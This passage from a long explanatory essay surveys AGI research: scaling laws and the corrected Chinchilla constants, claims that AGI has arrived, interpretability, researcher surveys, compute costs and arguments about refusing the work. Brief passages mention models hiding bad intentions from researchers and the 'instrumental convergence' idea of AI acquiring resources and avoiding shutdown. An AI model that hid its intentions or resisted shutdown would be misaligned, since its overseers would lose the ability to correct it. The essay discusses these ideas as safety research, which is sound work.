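DeepMind's Atari program was an early sign that a single method might work on many different tasks. In 2015 DeepMind reported results on 49 games, using the same network design and settings for each. The program received only the screen images and the score, and on 29 of the games it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. However, DeepMind trained a new copy of the network for every game, so a copy trained on one game couldn't play another.

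In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for translating between languages. Others soon found that the same design worked for writing, recognising images and processing speech, and DeepMind used a related one to predict the shapes of proteins. In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a single trained network that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. A user only had to describe the task or give a few examples.

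People disagree about why predicting text should lead to so many abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that guessing the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For instance, knowing that glass breaks helps to continue "she dropped the glass and it". He thinks language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can learn to do a much wider range of tasks. People can lose the use of language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

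A shared method also made the work much easier to divide. A better way to train transformers was useful to nearly everyone in machine learning, while a better memory for Soar was of little use to anyone who didn't use Soar. A student could spend a year on one small improvement, publish it at an ordinary conference without mentioning AGI or caring about it, and see a frontier lab adopt it.

### The Chinchilla formula

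The builders of Soar and OpenCog couldn't tell whether a new version was closer to general intelligence, but developers of language models could track the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 1.94 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

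In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that the loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow. The best-known formula of this kind comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. Then they fitted this equation to the results:

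*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training time and data.

To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

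*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, or about 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Suppose a laboratory has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly, so that *N* and *D* each grow by √10, or about 3.2 times. The model then has 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

*L* = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

A further tenfold increase would bring the loss to about 1.81. Each step is ten times as large as the one before but lowers the loss by less.

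How a laboratory divides its compute between model size and training data also matters. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Following similar reasoning, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

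Hoffmann and colleagues think the earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan's team used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to. Most of the models in the 2020 study were also quite small.

### The corrected constants

The form of the equation has lasted better than the numbers in it. Epoch AI's Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they took a graph from the paper and worked out the loss of 240 models from the positions and colours of the dots. Their best fit was:

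*L* = 1.82 + 482.0/*N*^0.348 + 2,085.4/*D*^0.366

The original fit looked suspicious because its margins of error were far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had given one quantity as between 0.454 and 0.455. Establishing a range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500. One of them later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. They had also rounded the published constants too much.

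| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |

With the new constants, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 rather than 0.07, and the lowest possible loss is 1.82. So the 2022 formula probably overstated the benefit of further scaling. Its constants also imply that a laboratory should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. The 2024 constants remove this contradiction, since they give about 20 as well.

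Laboratories now often ignore that ratio on purpose. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also has to pay each time somebody uses the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more data than the rule suggests to make them cheaper to run. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention evidence that the best ratio has fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better.

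Similar equations fit different systems. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that write by filling in blanks rather than going from left to right. Model size and data should again grow at the same rate, but these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule suggests. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies the method to biology, counting cells instead of words. The equation fits 22 combinations of model size and data to within about 2%. A laboratory entering a new field can therefore train small models first and estimate what a large one would achieve.

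Such estimates get worse as the gap between the small models and the large one widens. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), Li and Maddison fitted the Chinchilla equation only to the runs in the original data that used less compute, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The equation describes the full dataset well, but these predictions were noticeably worse. Their own equation, which also accounts for how many examples a model processes at a time, did better at up to 1,000 times the compute. They tested it on models of up to two billion parameters, so it may not work as well for the largest models.

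### What a planner can and can't learn from it

A laboratory deciding whether to spend $500 million on a training run can use a scaling law to choose the size of the model and the amount of data, estimate the loss, and compare that with the result of a $50 million run. Its managers can also check the loss during training, and if it is well above the predicted curve, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. DARPA's managers had no comparable way to predict results when they had to decide whether to continue BICA.

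However, people want a low loss for the abilities that come with it, and the formula doesn't show which abilities those will be. A model with a loss of 1.86 predicts text better than one with a loss of 1.94, but the planner can't tell from these numbers whether the better model will be able to find a bug in a program or translate Welsh.

Some abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps to solve, and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about 12% of such problems, while one that is right 98% of the time solves about 67%. Accuracy on each step might improve gradually, but someone who looked only at final answers would see mostly wrong answers turn into mostly right ones. Researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps arise this way. Either way, predicting a jump would require knowing how many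 steps the task takes and how the loss relates to accuracy on each step.

The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Since 2024, much of laboratories' progress has come from a later stage, in which models attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from the successful attempts. Two models with the same loss after the first stage can differ greatly after the later one.

So the loss is only a partial test of progress towards general intelligence. It still solved a practical problem that had troubled earlier AGI projects, because funders could estimate in advance roughly how far the loss would fall if they spent ten times as much. Whether a lower loss meant progress towards AGI depended on whether a better text predictor would also be more generally capable. By 2023, many people who had used ChatGPT believed that it would.

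### The reversal of prestige

At this point Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, changed their minds about how soon human-level AI might arrive. For years they had dismissed Legg's forecast that it would come by about 2028, and Legg told TIME that both had thought he was "pretty crazy". In 2023 both predicted it within 5 to 20 years, though the prospect alarmed them. A student with a sceptical supervisor could now cite two of the most famous researchers in machine learning as taking AGI seriously.

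Large companies changed too. The 2020 survey of AGI projects found none at Amazon, but by 2023 Amazon had a team with "artificial general intelligence" in its name. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work into a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Meta then tried to hire researchers from its rivals, and pay rose to levels more typical of professional sport. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that such offers went to only a few senior people. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. The *Wall Street Journal* put average stock compensation across OpenAI in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, perhaps ten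 times the salary of a new computer science professor.

High pay removed one of the old reasons to avoid direct work on AGI, because someone who has earned millions of dollars in three years can afford to lose a job. The pay doesn't prove that people respect the goal, since these companies were mainly paying for rare skills in training large models.

The labs were also hiring in large numbers, and OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff during 2026. Anthropic recruits people at the start of their careers through a fellows programme, which advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for its 2026 cohorts, several times what most American doctoral students receive.

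Doctoral students had begun moving to industry earlier. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, and about the same share stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. Most of those who went into industry probably didn't join an AGI company, so the figures show a move away from universities more clearly than a move towards AGI. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists largely of individual cases such as Deitke's, which are unusual. Still, a student could leave a doctorate to work on something called superintelligence and make colleagues envious, which suggests that the goal had become more accepted.

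### Claims that AGI has arrived

The systems had meanwhile become much more capable. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

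Two months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the start of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Both men run companies that benefit when people believe this. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

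The AGI Society, which grew out of the 2006 workshop, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who wants to call Astra general has to decide which of these results matter most.

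A result on ARC-AGI-3 also shows how hard it is to say what is being tested. In this benchmark, a program has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Anyone comparing Astra with people would probably allow it to remember what it was just thinking, since people can, but the score then depends partly on the software around the model. The organisers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

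Within days of these claims, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The AGI Society points out that an ability shown by several systems together isn't necessarily an ability of any one of them.

A more careful argument that AGI exists had already appeared in *Nature* in 2026, in a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Erika Johnson summarises it for their university, UC San Diego. They compare machines with individual humans. Nobody is an expert in everything, and people misremember things and make mistakes, yet we say they have general intelligence, so they argue that a machine shouldn't have to be perfect or know every subject. It doesn't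 need a body either, since Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

The four sorted the evidence into levels, much as we judge other people by how they cope with increasingly hard tasks. The first level was ordinary conversation and literacy. The second included gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third was revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four concluded that current language models had passed the first two levels, so denying that the models have general intelligence would mean denying that most people have it.

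The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, because benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions. We can usually infer a lot about a person from an exam, since someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, but the same inference may fail for a machine that learned in a different way. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people while reading far less than they do, instead of needing most of the internet.

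The comment is a convincing reply to anyone who demands perfection, and the results of late 2026 have strengthened it, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably belongs at the third level. But Marcus is right that a list of impressive results doesn't show how reliably a system handles something new. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. This is a better kind of standard than Brockman's or Huang's because a system could clearly fail it, though other researchers could reasonably choose another ten tasks.

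### The bitter lesson

The success of large models might mean that AI never needed a theory of the mind's parts. The usual source for this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

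Sutton's examples follow a common pattern. Researchers write what they know about chess, Go, speech or vision into a program, which helps in the short term and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, while computing gets cheaper and a simpler method based on search or learning outperforms theirs. He thought the contents of minds were too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build systems that can discover things for themselves. On this view, Cyc's hand-written facts and the answers that a phone company's programmers add by hand are the same kind of mistake.

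Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people were still part of the process. Image-recognition networks worked well partly because their designers had built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. People had also chosen the problem, designed the network and labelled the training images. Brooks thought Sutton had overlooked this human ingenuity, and that it was odd to recommend ever more computing when its price and energy use were already concerns.

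The lesson also doesn't help much in choosing between general methods. AIXItl is as general as a method can be and improves with more compute, but it would need tens of millions of years to choose an action. Evolution is also a general method and could in principle produce intelligence, given enough compute. Somebody still had to discover that transformers trained on text give good results at a price companies can pay. On a smaller scale, DeepMind made Chinchilla better than Gopher with the same compute by thinking about how to use it.

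Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they depend on text written by people, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. Others consider language models the clearest example so far, because very little in them is specific to grammar or to any subject. Both readings fit the essay, which suggests that the lesson is useful research advice but too vague to be a theory.

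### A science of training

Some researchers think a theory of deep learning is on its way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a field called "learning mechanics", which would describe how a network changes during training in the way that physics describes how objects move. They think this should be possible because researchers know the exact rule that changes a network at each step and can record every number inside it.

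One regularity they discuss concerns the size of those steps. Training is a bit like walking downhill in fog, where the height of the ground is the loss. At each step the network's parameters move in the direction that goes down most steeply, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. The sharpness, *s*, measures how tightly the ground curves. In the simplest valley, a single step changes the distance *x* from the bottom as follows:

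new *x* = (1 − η*s*) × old *x*

With η = 0.1 and *s* = 15, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5, so the walker crosses to the other side of the valley but ends up closer to the bottom. With *s* = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step ends further from the bottom. The boundary is *s* = 2/η, which is 20 here.

In experiments that feed the network all its data at every step, the sharpness usually rises until it is close to this boundary, 2/η, and then stays around there while the loss keeps falling. The simple valley doesn't explain why this happens.

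Theory has already had some practical use. It helped researchers find a way to set up networks so that the best learning rate for a small one also works for a large one, which saves laboratories from repeating an expensive search. But Simon and colleagues write that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines its exponents. Candidate explanations include the structure of the data and the way networks store more features than they have room for, but none can reliably predict the exponents in advance. The Chinchilla formula therefore describes the loss without explaining it, much as Kepler's laws described the orbits of the planets long before Newton explained them.

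Bergen, who thinks AGI already exists, agrees about this. In Johnson's article, he says that people have built very capable systems without knowing why their methods worked.

Even a complete learning mechanics would explain how networks learn but not what a general intelligence consists of. Of the things a builder would want from a design theory, the frontier labs now have a learning mechanism, a good estimate of the resources needed and a rough test for half-built systems. They lack an agreed goal. They also lack an account of the parts and how they interact, because the parts form during training.

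### Looking for the parts

Interpretability researchers try to find those parts by examining trained networks. For several years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into components and describing how they work together. Success would have produced the closest thing yet to a list of the parts of a general system.

On 3 December 2026 the team announced a change in priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words. Detecting them has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the decision was based partly on need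 as well as difficulty. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that they could solve directly.

Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A famous one in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks mix concepts together almost arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense to researchers, but 99% to 100% did in a model with later design improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire,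 believes people can now understand most neurons even in the largest language models, but calls this a working hypothesis.

Research by Anthropic's own fellows gives it some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it added the word "John", since the software is called John the Ripper and the other answer is the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

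Understanding single neurons falls far short of understanding how billions of them produce a proof. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Even if researchers worked out all the mechanisms of one model, they would still have to find out which of them any general intelligence needs and which are accidents of that model's training.

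## Why do many researchers still choose not to pursue it?

The richest companies in AI now pursue general intelligence, but many researchers outside them have other priorities. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

In the section on AGI, 77% of respondents thought it more important to give AI systems an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" than to pursue AGI directly, while the other 23% preferred direct pursuit. 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough, though most did not support halting AGI research.

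Neither main result shows how many researchers refuse to work on AGI. The options in the first question aren't opposites, since someone at a frontier lab could put acceptable risk first and still be building AGI. Answers to the second depend on what people understood by "current AI approaches". Early in 2025, many would have thought of ever larger text predictors, because training models on problems with checkable answers was still new. That training has since brought much of the progress. The 76% now look too pessimistic if it counts as scaling, but they may have been right if it counts as a new approach.

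Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on robots and other embodied systems. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the percentages are based on 147 to 261 people, although Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the base as 475. More than half of all respondents were in North America.

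### Newer surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, with 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Among respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. This is compatible with the AAAI results, since a person can expect AGI eventually and still doubt that scaling will produce it. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and respondents had to decide for themselves what AGI meant.

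The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, which a panel of experts made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. The definition was demanding, since a commercial system has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person.

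Experts have recently been too slow to raise their expectations. The same panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026. Henry Kautz, who wrote part of the AAAI report, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers' perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

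Fewer researchers may now doubt that AGI is feasible, but that doesn't mean more of them want to build it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### What a university can afford

One of O'Donovan's respondents complained that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", the chips used to train neural networks. Training Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, took about 5.9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A university group with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need almost six years to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same chips about 200 years.

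Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that most could use between one and eight AI chips at a time. National facilities are bigger, but many people share them. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol for researchers across Britain, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment for one company, about 190 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

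Researchers at frontier labs also have far more AI to help them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, about the most the US National Science Foundation gives a small computer-science project over three years. A university has to pay list price, while OpenAI presumably pays less for its own models.

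However, the gap only prevents universities from building the largest models. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four chips could train a model with a billion parameters in 18 days, although its original developers had used 64 chips for three days. Labs also adopt academic ideas. In 2022 Tri Dao and others at Stanford found a way to train transformers faster by moving less data in and out of the chip's main memory, and developers of large models soon used it. Pei Wang and Marcus Hutter needed hardly any computing power to develop their theories of intelligence. A researcher who wants to build AGI and lacks only computing power can join a lab, so cost can't be the main reason for anyone who could get a job there and doesn't want one.

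### Researchers who want another design

Some researchers want generally intelligent machines but don't expect to get them by enlarging language models. They include Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks. All three have organisations or allies working on alternatives.

Chollet founded the company Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop in 2025. It works on program synthesis, in which a computer looks for a short program that explains a few examples. In a typical ARC puzzle, you see three pairs of coloured grids and have to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The answer might be a two-step program that mirrors the shape and then colours it red. Once the computer has found the program, it can apply it exactly to a grid of any size. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so Ndea wants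 to use a neural network to suggest which ones to try first.

LeCun left Meta and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. The company is building "world models", which predict what will happen in a physical scene. A model that predicts every pixel of a video uses computation on unimportant details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In LeCun's design, one network turns each part of the video into a short list of numbers, which can omit such details, and a second network predicts the list for a missing part. The training method has to prevent the first network from producing the same list for every video, which would make the prediction trivially easy. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained such a model on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot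 recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

Sutton wants an agent that starts with little human knowledge and keeps learning for as long as it runs. Language models mostly stop learning when their developers finish training them. In 2024 Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and others reported in *Nature* that standard deep-learning methods gradually lose the ability to learn when training continues through a long series of new tasks. Resetting a few little-used units at each step largely prevented this in their experiments. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and was once Sutton's student, raised more than $1 billion in 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which also aims to build systems that learn from their own experience.

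Members of the AGI community have much less money. Goertzel and his colleagues are rebuilding OpenCog as Hyperon, in which logical reasoning, evolving programs and neural networks work on a shared store of knowledge.

People at the frontier labs can reply that their models keep passing tests designed to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on Chollet's own ARC-AGI-3 are a recent example. But the labs' methods have also moved towards their critics' ideas. Recent models try many possible solutions before answering, and they learn from trial and error as well as from human text. So a critic who said in 2023 that predicting text was not enough can claim to have been partly right, even if the labs themselves added what was missing.

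### Have money and hardware narrowed the field?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that ideas can win a "hardware lottery" because they suit the available chips. Graphics chips do the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, which is ideal for neural networks. They help much less with a program that follows a different chain of logical rules for each problem. So two equally good ideas could get very different results, and researchers would reasonably choose the one that ran faster.

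Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this kind of effect in the text of AI papers. They found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less diverse than purely academic research but more influential. A majority of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities.

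This is decent evidence of narrowing up to 2020, but it doesn't show that the narrowing was a mistake, because researchers also crowd into a method when it works. The large investments in LeCun's and Silver's companies suggest that money for alternatives exists in 2026, at least for the most famous people in the field. A 28-year-old with an equally unusual idea would find it much harder to raise money.

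### The case against AGI as the field's goal

Sixteen researchers object to the goal itself. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented their argument at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Two of them worked at Google, which owns one of the largest AGI labs. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. A field's goals should be specific enough for people to judge whether they are worthwhile and whether research is meeting them.
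2. AGI isn't specific. People disagree about what it means, partly because they value different things.
3. Making it the main goal aggravates existing problems in AI research.
4. Better definitions wouldn't fix this. A single goal for the whole field conflicts with having many specific ones, and words like "general" and "intelligence" attract hype however carefully researchers define them.
5. AI researchers should therefore stop treating AGI as their guiding goal and pursue many specific goals instead.

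The second premise is hard to deny. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but the paper cites news reports that OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed to define it as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, whether a system is AGI depends partly on what customers will pay.

For the third premise, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps". One, which they call generality debt, is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A team that builds a system to read chest X-rays has to decide early which diseases matter and how many missed cases are acceptable, while a team that builds a general model can leave those decisions to whoever uses it in a hospital. Another is bad science, because a vague goal makes it easy to claim success afterwards. They mention researchers who described a model's ability to link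 objects with their visual surroundings as a sign of "imagination" without checking whether it resembled human imagination.

Other traps concern who chooses the goal. Because current AGI projects need so much computing power, a few companies have a large say in what the field works on, and experts in other subjects have little. The paper suggests spreading computing power more evenly among different goals and approaches.

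The first premise may be too demanding. Biologists have studied life successfully without agreeing on a definition, and they still disagree about whether viruses are alive. The third premise is plausible, but the paper supports it mainly with examples and doesn't compare AGI research with other AI research. Teams were pursuing high scores on speech and image benchmarks long before AGI was fashionable, so some of these problems would probably remain if everyone dropped the term.

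Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They accept that some people, such as Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, have made thoughtful attempts, and they can't rule out success, but they think the hype would continue anyway. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they propose "the support and benefit of human beings". But that goal is no more specific than AGI, and people disagree at least as much about what benefits them.

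The paper's call for pluralism also supports AGI researchers to some extent. Mainstream AI research excluded general intelligence as a goal for decades, and the paper cites the long neglect of deep learning as an example of a field dropping an idea for poor reasons. The argument works best against organising the whole field around AGI. It gives individual researchers much less reason to avoid the subject, especially if they say exactly which abilities their work is meant to produce.

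### Refusing because of the danger

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Superintelligence here means systems that outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Someone could sign the statement and still work on a less powerful general system if they trusted their employer to stop before building superintelligence.

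*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They believed that AI progress might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't promise to stop working. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 12,000 staff, the signatories equal about a tenth of that number, though some work elsewhere.

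Far fewer people have refused the work outright. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He wouldn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Bengio has rejected only one kind of general system. He founded LawZero in 2025 to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

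Many researchers who fear the technology stay at the companies developing it. Common Dreams reports that several researchers at leading firms co-signed a warning by their colleague Coxon, who said the companies were "gambling with our lives". It also quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, who considers the risk from present models low but said that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" if development continues. Someone who believes that can reasonably conclude that safety research at a lab is the most useful job available.

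How common such fears appear depends on what a survey asks. Only about 3% of O'Donovan's respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, but people can think a danger deserves attention without worrying about it most. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% of the experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% of Field's experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Many researchers may therefore have rejected or ignored the case for danger without knowing one of its main arguments.

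### Why it is hard to stop alone

The usual reply to people who refuse is that somebody less careful will do the work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to examine a version of this problem in which a developer and a rival must each choose whether to let AI start designing better AI. A simple example with invented numbers shows why the choice is difficult.

Suppose a lab values winning the race at 10, its rival winning at 4, both waiting at 8, and a disaster at 0. If anyone starts, there is a 30% chance of disaster. If both start, each is equally likely to win. The average results for the lab are:

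| | Rival waits | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 8 | 2.8 |
| Lab starts | 7 | 4.9 |

Both labs would prefer to wait if each could trust the other to do the same, but the lab should start if it expects its rival to start. This is why the employees asked for tools to pace development instead of simply asking their own companies to stop.

If the chance of disaster is only 10%, starting alone is worth 9, more than the 8 from waiting. Each lab should then start whatever the other does, even though both would get only 6.3, less than if both had waited. With these values, trust is enough for both to wait only if the labs put the risk above 20%. Below that, they would need an enforceable agreement.

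Governments have so far shown little trust. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration answered that the United States can't pause because China won't. China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

A lab can usually replace someone who leaves, so one researcher's refusal to work on AGI changes little unless that person is exceptionally good or persuades others. Refusing may still be the right choice for someone who doesn't want to take part in something they consider reckless.

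### When AI does part of the research

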